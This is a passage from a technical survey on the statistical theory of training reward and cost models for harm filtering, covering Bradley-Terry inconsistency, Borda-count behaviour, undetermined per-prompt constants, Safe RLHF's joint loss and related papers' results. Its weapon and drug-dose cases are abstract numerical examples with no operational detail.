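*Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines triangle-curl, $\mathcal I$, as the average squared curl over three completions drawn at random for the same prompt. Wills, Li and colleagues prove that it is zero exactly when the comparisons follow the Bradley-Terry model. If each of the three is equally likely to be $a$, $b$ or $c$, they are all different with probability $\tfrac29$. Otherwise at least one completion repeats and the curl is zero, so the triangle-curl is $\tfrac29\times 2.74^2\approx 1.67$.

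This requirement is stricter than the absence of cycles. A cycle occurs when majorities judge $a$ worse than $b$, $b$ worse than $c$, and $c$ worse than $a$. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that some reward agrees with every majority if and only if there is no cycle. The shoplifting example has no cycle, so such a reward exists, but minimising the logistic loss does not find it.

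Wills and colleagues also give a calibration inequality. Let $P(g)$ be the share of comparisons that a function $g$ of the pair predicts correctly, with ties counted as half, and let $L(g)$ be its average logistic loss. Then

$$P^* - P(g) \;\le\; \sqrt{2\,\big(L(g)-L^*\big)},$$

where $P^*$ and $L^*$ are the best values that any function of the pair can reach. This is Zhang's inequality for single labels, applied to pairs. In the example, the best possible accuracy on comparisons is 70%, and the fitted scores reach 66.7%. Their excess loss is 0.059 nats, so the inequality allows a shortfall of up to 34 percentage points. It holds, but no score has an excess loss below 0.059, so the bound cannot fall below 34 points however long training continues.

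The excess loss that remains can come from the model or from the comparisons, and Wills and colleagues separate the two. For any class $S$ of scores,

$$\inf_{f\in S}\big(L(\Delta_f)-L^*\big) \;\le\; \tfrac18\,\inf_{f\in S}\mathbb E\big[(\Delta_f-\Delta_{f^*})^2\big] + \tfrac1{24}\,\mathcal I.$$

Here $\Delta_f$ is the difference $f(x)-f(x')$, and $f^*(x)$ is the average of $\ell(x,u)$ over a random completion $u$ for the same prompt. Of all score differences, $\Delta_{f^*}$ is the closest to the log-odds in mean square. The first term on the right measures how well the class can approximate $f^*$. If $f^*$ is smooth enough, this term shrinks towards zero as the network grows. The triangle-curl term depends only on the annotators and on which completions they see, so a larger network does not reduce it. A finite dataset adds an estimation error, which can grow with the size of the network.

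In the example, the triangle-curl term is 0.070 nats. The actual excess is 0.039 nats under this sampling, in which a third of the pairs match a completion with itself and add nothing. The upper bound is therefore a reasonable estimate here. Wills and colleagues also prove a lower bound of $\tfrac{\delta^2}{6}\mathcal I$ when all true and predicted probabilities lie between $\delta$ and $1-\delta$. Because the data include a probability of 0.95, this bound is at most 0.0007 nats, which shows little more than that the excess is positive.

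Making the model's internal representation richer can even expose more of the inconsistency. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) splits the excess loss into two parts: the information lost when the representation treats different completions as identical, and the loss from fitting a single score to the comparisons between completions it can tell apart. If a network cannot tell $a$ from $c$, it must give them the same score, which loses any preference between them. Once it can tell all three completions apart, it has to fit all three of their inconsistent comparisons. In experiments on synthetic data and three real preference datasets (jokes, sushi and chatbot answers), the total was often lowest at an intermediate size of representation. The best size for harm comparisons could be quite different, since these datasets were about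 other kinds of preference.

The logistic fit can still rank the completions correctly when the curl is not zero. If the three probabilities were all 0.60, the curl would be 0.41, but the fit would still put $a$ first and $c$ last. Even when the curl is zero, the score may not measure harm. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) gives the example of annotators who systematically favour familiar formats or concise answers. The Bradley-Terry model can fit such a habit perfectly, and the reward then includes it.

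### Total wins and the Borda count

When annotators compare all pairs equally often, we can find the order of the fitted scores without fitting anything. At the minimum of the logistic loss, the slope with respect to each score is zero, which gives

$$\sum_{x'\ne x}\frac{1}{1+e^{-(f(x)-f(x'))}} \;=\; \sum_{x'\ne x}\rho(x,x').$$

The left side is the number of wins the model predicts for $x$ against all the other completions, and the right side is the expected number of actual wins. A completion with a higher score has more predicted wins, so it also has more expected actual wins. In the example, $a$ has $0.55+0.60=1.15$ expected wins, $b$ has $0.45+0.95=1.40$ and $c$ has $0.05+0.40=0.45$.

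Ranking candidates by total wins is a voting rule called the Borda count. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that Bradley-Terry training follows this rule whenever something that affects the comparisons is missing from the model's input. The paper calls this missing information hidden context. It can be the annotator's identity or the criterion that annotators used, as when a developer trains one reward model on both the helpfulness and the harmlessness comparisons in HH-RLHF.

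Sun and colleagues propose an alternative to the Bradley-Terry model. They treat each completion in a comparison as a separate example labelled "winner" or "loser", train an ordinary classifier on these labels, and use its log-odds as the reward. If all pairs are equally frequent, the probability of being a winner is 0.575 for $a$, 0.70 for $b$ and 0.225 for $c$, so $b$ ranks first, then $a$, then $c$, as under the Bradley-Terry model.

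The link to the Borda count depends on how developers choose the pairs. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, draw both completions independently from the same distribution and count wins against opponents from that distribution. They see no obvious way to extend the link to pairs chosen together. Even with independent draws, the order of $a$ and $b$ in our example depends on how often $c$ is drawn. If $c$ makes up less than one eighth of the draws, $a$ ranks above $b$, and if it makes up more, $b$ ranks above $a$. So a developer could reverse the order of $a$ and $b$ by sampling vague answers more often, even if the annotators' preferences stayed the same.

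Pukdee and colleagues explain that, in general, the logistic fit minimises the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true and predicted comparison probabilities, weighted by how often each pair appears. When no score can fit every pair, the logistic fit matches the frequent pairs best. If annotators compared $a$ with $b$ more than 3.5 times as often as each of the other pairs, the fit would put $a$ first. Deliberately reweighting the pairs can use the same effect. Dong and colleagues cite a result by Hollender and Kraiczy that a suitably reweighted Bradley-Terry loss follows majority judgements when rewards are linear.

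The counterexample refutes the claim that calibration guarantees the majority order, but it does not show that the majority order is a better target than the Borda order. In the example, 95% of annotators place $b$ first or second, while 35% place $a$ last, so a developer could reasonably regard $b$ as the worst of the three.

Gölz and colleagues compare voting rules by the average utility of the result across users. They assume each user has utilities between 0 and 1 and makes choices according to a personal Bradley-Terry model. Suppose users pick the worst possible completion over the best one 1% of the time. If reinforcement learning can move freely away from the original language model, the best achievable average utility is at most about 5.5 times what the Borda rule achieves. For Nash learning from human feedback, which trains a language model directly on win rates without a reward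 model, the corresponding factor is at most 2.34. If the language model can move only a limited distance, the worst-case factor for the Borda-like reward grows exponentially as users become more decisive, and it has no bound if pairs are not drawn independently. These are worst cases over all possible populations, so typical losses may be much smaller.

### The undetermined constant

Adding the same number to every score leaves the loss on comparisons unchanged, and with same-prompt comparisons the number can differ from prompt to prompt. If we replace every score $f(x)$ by $f(x)+k(u)$, where $u$ is the prompt of $x$ and $k$ is any function of the prompt, then $k(u)$ cancels in the difference between the scores of two completions of the same prompt. The loss on every comparison stays the same for any surrogate, even if the comparisons follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, so same-prompt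 comparisons leave one constant per prompt undetermined.

Suppose one prompt asks for help with a weapon and another asks about drug doses, and a model scores two completions of each prompt by their log-odds of harm. We then subtract 5 from both scores for the weapon prompt.

| Completion | Harm probability | Original score | Score after the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapon prompt, full instructions | 0.95 | 2.94 | $-2.06$ |
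| Weapon prompt, partial instructions | 0.60 | 0.41 | $-4.59$ |
| Dose prompt, frank answer | 0.30 | $-0.85$ | $-0.85$ |
| Dose prompt, cautious answer | 0.02 | $-3.89$ | $-3.89$ |

Both sets of scores have the same loss and accuracy on comparisons. The original scores classify and rank all four completions correctly. After the shift, a filter with its cut-off at zero passes everything, and the frank answer about doses ranks as the most harmful of the four. So high accuracy on held-out comparisons is no evidence that a reward model can work as a filter.

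The constant $k(u)$ does not affect reinforcement learning with the penalty described earlier. It multiplies the probability of every completion for a prompt by the same factor, $e^{-k(u)/\tau}$, which cancels when the probabilities are scaled to sum to 1. The constants do matter when a developer blocks completions above a fixed score, looks for the most harmful outputs across many prompts, or reports an average reward.

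A trained network has some value for each constant, because all prompts share the same weights. Its architecture, its starting weights and the similarities between prompts determine that value, and the comparison loss does not correct it. *ResponseRank* (2025) makes the same point about subject areas. If annotators compare poems only with poems and code only with code, the data give no basis for comparing a poem's score with that of a piece of code.

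*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) recommends adding a calibration layer that converts reward scores into probabilities for uses such as safety filtering. A layer that takes only the score as input and preserves the order of the scores can correct an overall shift but not shifts that differ between prompts. In the example, any cut-off on the shifted scores that blocks the full weapon instructions also blocks the frank answer about doses.

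Comparisons between completions for different prompts would fix the constants relative to one another. Sun and colleagues see no theoretical reason to restrict comparisons to a single prompt. They argue that mixing prompts makes annotations more accurate, because completions for different prompts tend to differ more in reward and larger differences are easier to judge. In their model with normally distributed rewards, doubling the variance of the rewards raises the share of correct judgements from 67.5% to 72.5%. But the model assumes that accuracy depends only on the size of the difference. Annotators may find it harder to compare a slur in one conversation with a drug dose in another than to compare two answers to the same question.

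If such comparisons link all the prompts, they determine the rewards up to a single constant added to every completion's reward. This constant doesn't change the order of the completions, but it does change which ones a filter blocks. Only information about individual completions, such as harm labels, can determine it.

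## One score trained on both harm labels and comparisons

An obvious remedy for the undetermined constant is to train one score on both comparisons and harm labels. Dai and colleagues did this in 2023 for Safe RLHF, their method for training helpful and harmless language models. Later work has both reused and criticized the design.

### The cost model of Safe RLHF

Safe RLHF uses two scores. A reward model measures helpfulness, and a cost model gives the harm score $f$. Suppose an annotator judges $x$ more harmful than $x'$, and the two completions have the labels $y$ and $y'$. The cost model's loss on this pair is

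$$\varphi\big(f(x)-f(x')\big)+\varphi\big(y f(x)\big)+\varphi\big(y' f(x')\big),$$

where $\varphi$ is the logistic loss. The first term is the Bradley-Terry loss on the comparison, and the other two are the ordinary logistic loss on each label.

Dai and colleagues point out that the label terms are also comparisons, made against a hypothetical borderline completion $x_0$ that lies exactly between safe and unsafe and has a score of zero. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the probability that annotators judge $x$ worse than $x_0$ is $1/(1+e^{-f(x)})$, which is also the model's harm probability for $x$. A "harmful" label therefore acts as a win for $x$ against $x_0$, and a "benign" label as a loss. Because the borderline completion has a score of zero for every prompt, the constants are no longer free.

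Reinforcement learning uses both kinds of information. Training maximises the helpfulness reward while keeping the language model's average cost below a threshold. A multiplier on the cost grows while the average is above the threshold and shrinks once it is below. The position of zero therefore determines how heavily the algorithm penalises cost, and which completions become more likely depends on the order of the scores.

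Dai and colleagues trained a new cost model in each of three rounds, then a unified one on balanced data from all three. The unified model ranked 70.44% of test pairs as the annotators did and classified 85.83% of completions correctly. The ranking figure may be fairly close to the highest achievable, because crowdworkers agreed with each other on just 66.53% of safety annotations. If that is the chance that two annotators rank a pair the same way, no score could match one annotator's choices on more than about 79% of pairs.

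They also tried using the raw output of a safety classifier as the cost, but harmlessness improved much less, possibly because labels don't show which of two harmful completions is worse. When they removed the label terms instead, the cost had no meaningful zero, so the algorithm could only use a fixed weight on it. None of the seven fixed weights they tried, from 0.01 to 100, did as well as the full method. GPT-4 judged these comparisons, and the classifier result is a single point on a graph, so I wouldn't rely much on its size.

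The average cost also depends on how large the scores are. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of two completions with costs of $-10$ and 5. Their average is $-2.5$, which satisfies a threshold of zero even though the second completion is unsafe. Counting only positive costs prevents the safe completion from offsetting the unsafe one. With that change, the share of a 7-billion-parameter model's outputs that the cost model rated safe rose from 90.58% to 96.08%. On a mostly different set of prompts, the share that GPT-4 rated safe rose from 51.16% to 72.03%.

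### The objection that comparisons overwhelm labels

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, argue that the comparison term can cause a safe completion to be scored as harmful. When an annotator compares two harmless completions, the annotator must still mark one as "more harmful", which raises its score. They add that $K$ completions give $K(K-1)/2$ comparisons but only $K$ labels, so the comparisons should outweigh the labels as $K$ grows.

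Their toy calculation has a very safe completion with a score of $-0.9$ and a slightly worse one with an unknown score $s$. Annotators label both "benign", and $N$ comparisons all pick the second as more harmful. The terms that involve $s$ are

$$N\,\varphi(s+0.9)+K\,\varphi(-s),$$

and setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\frac{N}{K}=\frac{1+e^{s+0.9}}{1+e^{-s}}.$$

Five completions give ten comparisons, so $N/K$ is 2. The right side is 1.95 at $s=0.1$, so the second completion gets a score of about 0.1 and counts as unsafe, although every annotator labelled it safe.

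The algebra is correct, but the calculation fixes the safer completion's score at $-0.9$, while training leaves both scores free. If we set them to $-2t$ and $-t$, the comparison loss and both label losses go to zero as $t$ grows. A positive score for the second completion would add at least $K\log 2$ to the label loss. Minimising the total loss therefore sends both scores to minus infinity, with the correct signs and order, however many comparisons there are.

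Real scores stay finite, partly because Dai and colleagues penalized squared scores in their second and third rounds, but the objection still fails. With one comparison, one label per completion and a penalty of 0.01 times the sum of the squared scores, the best scores are about $-4.5$ and $-2.0$.

The count of labels is also wrong for Dai and colleagues' loss. Each pair adds its own two label terms, so a completion's label enters the loss as often as its comparisons do. If we replace $K$ with $N$ in the toy calculation and still hold the first score at $-0.9$, the second score is $-0.45$, which is on the correct side.

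Another example from Pandit and colleagues has a safe completion scored at $-0.916$ and an unsafe one at 2.609. They report a joint loss of 12.2 for this correctly scored pair and conclude that the loss penalises safe completions too heavily. But they treat the safer completion as the winner, whereas in Safe RLHF's harm data the winner is the more harmful one. With the correct convention, the loss is 0.44.

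### A joint minimum with the wrong sign

The worry behind the objection is still justified, because the joint loss can fail when annotators disagree about the labels. For example, one answer about drug doses might have a harm probability of 0.4 and a slightly less frank one 0.3, so the best decision is to pass both. Annotators might still judge the franker answer worse 95% of the time if they largely agree on how severe the answers are but have different thresholds for calling an answer harmful.

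Let $s$ be the franker answer's score and $t$ the other's. The expected joint loss is

$$0.95\,\varphi(s-t)+0.05\,\varphi(t-s)+0.4\,\varphi(s)+0.6\,\varphi(-s)+0.3\,\varphi(t)+0.7\,\varphi(-t).$$

With $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$, the slopes are zero when

$$\sigma(s-t)+\sigma(s)=1.35,\qquad \sigma(t-s)+\sigma(t)=0.35.$$

The loss is strictly convex, so its minimum at $s\approx 0.08$ and $t\approx -1.51$ is unique. A filter would block the franker answer, which is the wrong decision 60% of the time, while allowing it would be wrong 40% of the time.

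| | Franker answer | Other answer | Probability that the franker one is judged worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.95 |
| Fit to labels only | 0.40 (score $-0.41$) | 0.30 (score $-0.85$) | 0.61 |
| Fit to labels and comparison | 0.52 (score 0.08) | 0.18 (score $-1.51$) | 0.83 |

Adding the two slope conditions gives $\sigma(s)+\sigma(t)=0.70$, the sum of the true harm probabilities. The comparison can therefore move predicted harm from one completion to the other but cannot change the pair's total. The opposite error can occur when both harm probabilities are above one half. If they are 0.7 and 0.6 and annotators judge the first completion worse 95% of the time, the scores are 1.51 and $-0.08$, and the filter does not flag the second completion.

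The logistic loss is calibrated for both the labels and this comparison. Yet minimising the sum of the label and comparison losses gives a wrong decision, even with exact probabilities and unrestricted scores. A sum of calibrated losses therefore need not be calibrated. The correct decisions are compatible here, since the label-only scores have the right signs and the right order. The losses conflict over the size of the gap between the scores, since the comparison loss is lowest at a gap of 2.94 and the label losses at 0.44.

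How often could this happen? Suppose a completion with harm probability $\eta<\tfrac12$ appears in one comparison with a completion whose harm probability is $\eta'\le\eta$, and annotators judge the first worse with probability $\rho$. Its score at the joint minimum is positive exactly when

$$\rho > 2-2\eta-\eta'.$$

In the example, the wrong sign appears once $\rho$ exceeds 0.90. Since $\rho$ is at most 1, the formula shows that a benign completion can get the wrong sign only if its harm probability is above one third. The failure in the example is narrow, because the best scores with $s=0$ have a loss only 0.001 nats higher, and an imperfect training run could end with $s$ on either side of zero.

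Giving the comparisons less weight helps. If we multiply the comparison term by $w$, the condition becomes

$$\rho > \tfrac32-\eta-\eta'+\frac{\tfrac12-\eta}{w}.$$

At $w=\tfrac12$ the threshold for the example rises to 1, so the franker answer gets the correct sign. At $w=0.1$, the only benign completions that can still get the wrong sign are those with harm probabilities above about 0.46. No fixed positive weight works for every distribution, because a distribution can always include completions with harm probabilities closer to one half.

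### When the two terms agree

Both terms reach their minimum together if the comparison's log-odds equal the difference between the two completions' log-odds of harm:

$$\log\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}=\log\frac{\eta}{1-\eta}-\log\frac{\eta'}{1-\eta'}.$$

Since a label is a comparison with the borderline completion $x_0$, this condition means that the curl of the triangle $x$, $x'$, $x_0$ is zero. The drug answers would meet it at $\rho=0.61$, but at $\rho=0.95$ their curl is 2.50. Pairs built from harm labels, with one harmful and one benign completion, always meet it. The label and comparison terms also agree in the limit for two completions that everyone labels "benign", because both scores can fall without bound while keeping whatever gap best fits the comparison.

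The same issue arises in recommendation and search. *Regression Compatible Listwise Objectives for Calibrated Ranking with Binary Relevance* (2022) describes a logistic loss on single labels and a ranking loss over whole lists as "inherently conflicting", because their minima differ. It transforms the scores before applying the ranking loss, so that one set of scores minimises both. *Understanding the Ranking Loss for Recommendation with Sparse User Feedback* (2024) responds to this kind of argument by noting that two losses with different minima can still be compatible, just as regularisation penalties are useful even though their minima differ from those of the losses they accompany. It also shows that the single-label and pair losses both always raise the scores of clicked items and lower those of the rest.

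That reply works for clicks because the pairs come from the labels. It doesn't apply to Safe RLHF, where annotators also compare two benign completions. The comparison raises the score of the worse completion, while its benign label lowers it.

The transformation idea works better here. In the drug example, multiplying score differences by 6.7 inside the comparison term would let the label-only scores minimise both the label and comparison terms. A single multiplier works for a whole dataset only if the log-odds of comparisons are proportional to the differences in log-odds of harm. Otherwise, a model would need separate outputs for classifying and ranking.

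### Dropping the comparisons

Pandit and colleagues avoid the conflict by training the cost model in their method, CS-RLHF, on labels alone. They add a classification layer to LLaMA-2-7B-chat and train it together with the top six layers on 2,500 labelled prompt-response pairs. The model is trained with the ordinary logistic loss and outputs a harm probability. During reinforcement learning, they replace Safe RLHF's changing multiplier with a fixed penalty that applies only when the average cost is above the threshold.

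They tested the two changes separately, and people judged the resulting language models' responses:

| Cost model | Training objective | Safe | Safe and helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Safe RLHF | 64.0% | 59.2% |
| Safe RLHF | CS-RLHF | 70.3% | 63.0% |
| CS-RLHF | Safe RLHF | 75.3% | 65.6% |
| CS-RLHF | CS-RLHF | 93.6% | 90.3% |

The new cost model clearly helped, but this is weak evidence about the effect of the comparisons, because more than the loss changed. The new model also started from a different network, one already trained for chat, and used different training data. The test prompts came from the same curated collection as that data.

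In another test, Pandit and colleagues trained their model on Safe RLHF's training data and compared the two cost models on 1,000 of its test examples.

| Cost model | Safe examples passed | Unsafe examples flagged | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | 44 of 466 | 534 of 534 | 57.8% |
| CS-RLHF | 444 of 466 | 526 of 534 | 97.0% |

The 57.8% is hard to reconcile with the 85.83% that Dai and colleagues reported for their unified model, and the gap is far too large to be sampling error. Results for the outputs of the Safe RLHF language model show a similar mismatch. Peng and colleagues found that a released Safe RLHF cost model rated 90.58% of them safe, while Pandit and colleagues found that it rated only 94 of 1,000 safe. The prompts were different, which may explain part of this, but a different model version or a misplaced cut-off could explain more.

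A misplaced cut-off alone doesn't explain all the results, though. Human experts confirmed 86 of those 94 responses as safe, or 91.5%. The CS-RLHF model passed 786 of the same 1,000 responses, and the experts confirmed 90.8% of them as safe. If the Safe RLHF scores ranked responses well by safety, the 94 should have had a noticeably higher share of safe responses than the 786.

Pandit and colleagues suggest a second cause, that the older model reacts to keywords. It gave a positive score of 0.70 to a refusal that called social engineering dangerous and unethical. If this reaction to keywords is the main problem, developers could fix it with better training examples and keep the comparisons.

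In later work from the Safe RLHF group, Ji and colleagues asked people to grade the safety of completions and found that a cost of zero fell between the grades for "unsafe" and "safe", as it should. Their text describes a pairwise ranking loss with added label terms, but the printed formula contains only the label terms, so we can't tell which of the two losses produced this result.

### The Configurable Safety Reward Model

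Jiang and colleagues built a more recent model, the Configurable Safety Reward Model (CSRM), from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They also trained it on both harm labels and comparisons, but changed what they compared. CSRM takes a conversation and a written safety policy as input, and its harm score is the same log-ratio as a guard model's. A developer can change the policy without retraining the model.

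The label term is the usual loss on the correct verdict. Many of the comparisons hold the completion fixed and vary the policy, so that the same text should get a higher harm score under a stricter rule:

$$\varphi\big(f(x,\text{strict})-f(x,\text{lenient})-m\big),$$

where $m$ is an optional margin. The published formula has the two policies the other way round, which looks like a misprint, since the trained model does give higher rewards under permissive policies. The training data also include 83,000 of Safe RLHF's comparisons between completions.

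Making the policy pairs required no new human annotation. A language model listed types of violation within a category such as violence, sorted them by severity, and wrote guidelines of increasing strictness, starting with one that forbade only the most severe types. A guideline meant to be stricter sometimes flagged less, so Jiang and colleagues kept a pair only if they could be 95% confident that the stricter guideline flagged more than 95% of what the looser one flagged. When two of the researchers checked 100 of the remaining pairs by hand, 85% had the intended order.

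A second augmentation changed the labels. For each conversation, a reasoning model wrote one new rule that the conversation would break and one that it would not. Adding the first rule to a policy turned a safe example into an unsafe one. The ablations separate the effects of the two augmentations. CoSApien and DynaBench test the model on written policies that it did not see in training. Lower calibration error is better.

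| Version | F1, CoSApien | F1, DynaBench | Calibration error, CoSApien | Ranking accuracy, Safe RLHF pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither augmentation | 0.824 | 0.668 | 0.141 | 66.1% |
| Strictness pairs only | 0.815 | 0.692 | 0.123 | 76.6% |
| Both | 0.946 | 0.758 | 0.076 | 76.3% |

The strictness pairs raised ranking accuracy by ten points and had little effect on classification, so there is no sign here that comparisons pushed many completions across the classification threshold. The invented rules account for most of the gain in classification. Jiang and colleagues credit the strictness pairs with most of the improvement in calibration, but the invented rules lowered calibration error more, both on CoSApien (from 0.123 to 0.076) and on BeaverTails, a more conventional safety dataset.

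The joint loss may have caused so little trouble partly because of the weight on the comparisons. Jiang and colleagues used a factor of 0.1 to balance the two objectives. If that factor multiplies the comparison term, the earlier formula suggests that only completions with harm probabilities close to one half are at risk. This estimate is rough because the formula assumes one comparison per pair of labels.

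Their test of the margin fits the theory better. A positive $m$ pushes the scores further apart, whether or not the labels support a larger gap. On a smaller network, Qwen3-2B, raising $m$ from 0 to 0.5 and then 1 lowered the F1 score on CoSApien from 0.890 to 0.842 and then 0.757, and raised the calibration error from 0.067 to 0.097 and then 0.145. They set the margin to zero in their main experiments.

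Jiang and colleagues then trained Mistral-7B on five policies, using CSRM's score multiplied by a helpfulness score as the reward. With an online reinforcement learning algorithm, the combined safety and helpfulness score averaged 3.87, compared with 3.28 when the unmodified Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct supplied the safety reward. The gain came from helpfulness, which averaged 4.80 instead of 3.61. The safety score was lower, at 0.81 instead of 0.90. They did not repeat this experiment with a version of CSRM trained only on labels, so we don't know how much the comparisons contributed.

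## What changes when the model class is limited

The theorem on classification-calibrated losses assumes that each completion's score can vary independently of the others. A real model uses the same weights for every completion, so raising one score usually changes others. A calibrated loss can then lead to wrong decisions even when annotators always agree and the developer has unlimited labels.

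Suppose a model's only input is one number $x$ per completion, and its harm score is $wx$, where $w$ is a single weight. Of all completions, 80% are harmful and have $x=1$, and the other 20% are benign and have $x=10$. Because $x$ is always positive, a filter that blocks scores above zero will block everything if $w>0$ and pass everything if $w\le 0$. It is wrong on 20% of completions if it blocks everything and on 80% if it passes everything.

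The average logistic loss is

$$0.8\log(1+e^{-w})+0.2\log(1+e^{10w}).$$

The loss has slope $-0.4+1=0.6$ at $w=0$, so it falls as $w$ becomes negative. It reaches its minimum of 0.656 nats at $w\approx-0.13$, while every positive weight gives a loss above 0.693. Training to the minimum therefore produces the filter that is wrong on 80% of completions.

The error rate depends only on how many completions are misclassified, but the slope of the loss also depends on how far each score moves when the weight changes. Benign completions are a quarter as common as harmful ones here, but their scores move ten times as far. Other convex calibrated losses have the same problem, because the slope of the average loss at $w=0$ is $-1.2\,\varphi'(0)$, which is positive for all of them. The average hinge loss, for example, is lowest at $w=-0.1$.

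The logistic minimum ranks every harmful completion above every benign one, with scores of $-0.13$ and $-1.31$ respectively, so its AUC is 1. Any positive weight gives a lower error rate but reverses the ranking, so its AUC is 0. The logistic model would therefore be the better reward model, although it fails as a filter with the cut-off at zero. Moving the cut-off to $-0.5$ would correct the filter. Adding an intercept to the model would also correct it, since a score of $5.5-x$ has the right sign for every completion.

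### H-consistency and minimizability gaps

Let $H$ be the set of models that training can choose from. Finocchiaro and colleagues call a loss $H$-consistent if bringing the surrogate loss down to the lowest value in $H$ also brings the error down to the lowest value in $H$. In the example above, the logistic loss fails this test. *A Universal Growth Rate for Learning with Smooth Surrogate Losses* (2024) points out a further weakness, that such a property says nothing about models that only come close to the minimum. Recent work therefore looks for an inequality, called an $H$-consistency bound:

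$$R(f)-R^*(H)+M(H)\;\le\;\Gamma\big(L(f)-L^*(H)+M_\varphi(H)\big).$$

Here $R(f)$ is the error rate and $L(f)$ the average surrogate loss, $R^*(H)$ and $L^*(H)$ are their lowest values in $H$, and $\Gamma$ is a non-decreasing function with $\Gamma(0)=0$. The two $M$ terms are minimizability gaps. For the surrogate loss,

$$M_\varphi(H)=L^*(H)-\mathbb E_x\Big[\inf_{f\in H}C_{\eta(x)}(f(x))\Big],$$

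and $M(H)$ is the same quantity for the 0-1 loss. $L^*(H)$ comes from a single model that handles every completion, whereas the second term allows a different model from $H$ for each completion. The gap is therefore the cost of having to use one set of weights for everything. If $H$ contains every function of a completion, both gaps are zero, and the inequality becomes an ordinary bound on excess error, as *Linear-Core Surrogates* (2026) notes.

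In the example, a large positive weight suits the harmful completions and a large negative one suits the benign completions, so the second term is zero. The gaps are 0.656 for the logistic loss and 0.20 for the error rate. Training cannot reduce them, because they depend only on the class and the distribution. The function $\Gamma$ is $\sqrt{2t}$, the same as for unrestricted scores, because $wx$ can take any value at any single $x$. At the logistic minimum, the left side of the bound is $0.80-0.20+0.20=0.80$ and the right side is $\sqrt{2\times0.656}\approx1.15$. The bound holds, but it allows any error rate because the right side exceeds 1. So a loss can have an $H$-consistency bound without being $H$-consistent in Finocchiaro and colleagues' sense.

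A class can be restricted without having a gap. One example is the class of all functions with scores between $-1$ and $1$. The best logistic score for the weapon instructions in the running example is 2.94, which is outside this range, so the class cannot reach the lowest possible loss. The shortfall is its approximation error. But each completion's score can be chosen independently within the range, so the gap is zero and the minimiser makes every decision correctly. For single labels, the gap is never larger than the approximation error. *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (2025) argues that bounds with gaps are more informative than bounds with approximation errors alone.

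### Constraints on decisions

A developer may deliberately limit the model class to make a filter easy to explain. Kitagawa, Sakaguchi and Tetenov (2021), in *Constrained Classification and Policy Learning*, study rules about which inputs a classifier may flag. They prove that if a rule restricts only the decisions and leaves the scores otherwise free, hinge losses are the only surrogates that always lead to the best permitted classifier.

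Suppose moderators give each completion a severity grade, and a filter that blocks one grade must also block all higher grades. The grading misses one kind of harm, so most completions in the lowest grade are harmful.

| Grade | Share | Harm probability | Error added if passed | Error added if blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0.90 | 18 points | 2 points |
| 1 | 50% | 0.30 | 15 points | 35 points |
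| 2 | 30% | 0.90 | 27 points | 3 points |

The best permitted filter blocks only grade 2 and has an error rate of 36%. Blocking everything fixes the decision on grade 0 but gets grade 1 wrong, which raises the error rate to 40%. Yet its logistic loss is 0.032 nats lower. The $\psi$-transform of the logistic loss grows roughly with the square of $\theta=|2\eta-1|$, so the loss gives the clear cases in grade 0 too much weight relative to the less clear ones in grade 1. For the hinge loss, $\psi(\theta)=\theta$, so the trade-off is the same as for the error rate.

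The hinge loss can lose this advantage when the form of the score is also restricted. Kitagawa and colleagues show that it still finds the best filter among all non-decreasing scores between $-1$ and $1$, but can miss it among non-decreasing linear scores. The score $wx$ fails in this way because one group's score must always be ten times the other's. If the two scores only had to have the same sign, both the hinge and logistic losses would lead to blocking everything, which is the better decision.

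### Cost weights in small models

For an unrestricted model, weighting the loss by the costs of errors leads to the same decisions as moving the threshold afterwards. Finocchiaro and colleagues show why this breaks down for linear models. In their example, each input has two features, and the probability of the positive label (here, "harmful") is $1/(1+e^{-2x_1/x_2})$. If the costs put the threshold at a harm probability of $\alpha$, the best filter blocks an input when

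$$x_1\;\ge\;\tfrac12\log\!\left(\tfrac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\right)x_2.$$

The boundary is a straight line whose tilt depends on $\alpha$. The data are symmetric, so a linear model trained on the unweighted logistic loss uses only $x_1$. Changing that model's threshold moves its vertical boundary left or right but doesn't tilt it.

Finocchiaro and colleagues prove that the weighted hinge loss finds the best decisions if the class contains them and its scores can approach $+1$ and $-1$. To meet the second condition, they pass the linear score through a function that levels off at those values, $\tanh(w\cdot x/2)$. The hinge loss of this squashed score is $1-\tanh(m/2)$, where $m$ is the margin before squashing. This is the sigmoid loss, which is calibrated but not convex, so getting the guarantee this way makes optimisation harder. In the $wx$ example, the loss approaches its lowest value, 0.4,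 as $w$ grows, and positive $w$ is the right sign for a filter with its cut-off at zero. But the loss also has a local minimum of 0.93 near $w=-0.2$, and gradient descent started at $w=0$ would move towards it.

The weighted logistic loss has no such guarantee. In another example from the same paper, a linear rule makes every decision correctly with $\alpha=0.3$, but minimising the weighted logistic loss gives a different rule, which passes an input that has a harm probability of 0.42 and makes up 5% of the data.

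Their experiments compare the methods on a synthetic version of the first example and on a credit-risk dataset, weighting one kind of error five times as heavily as the other. The table gives the average weighted error on test data, so lower is better.

| Task | Model | Unweighted logistic | With chosen threshold | Weighted logistic | Weighted hinge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | Linear | 0.427 | 0.391 | 0.313 | 0.304 |
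| Synthetic | 4-layer network | 0.370 | 0.331 | 0.317 | 0.303 |
| Credit risk | Linear | 0.756 | 0.626 | 0.573 | 0.572 |
| Credit risk | 4-layer network | 0.747 | 0.614 | 0.602 | 0.608 |

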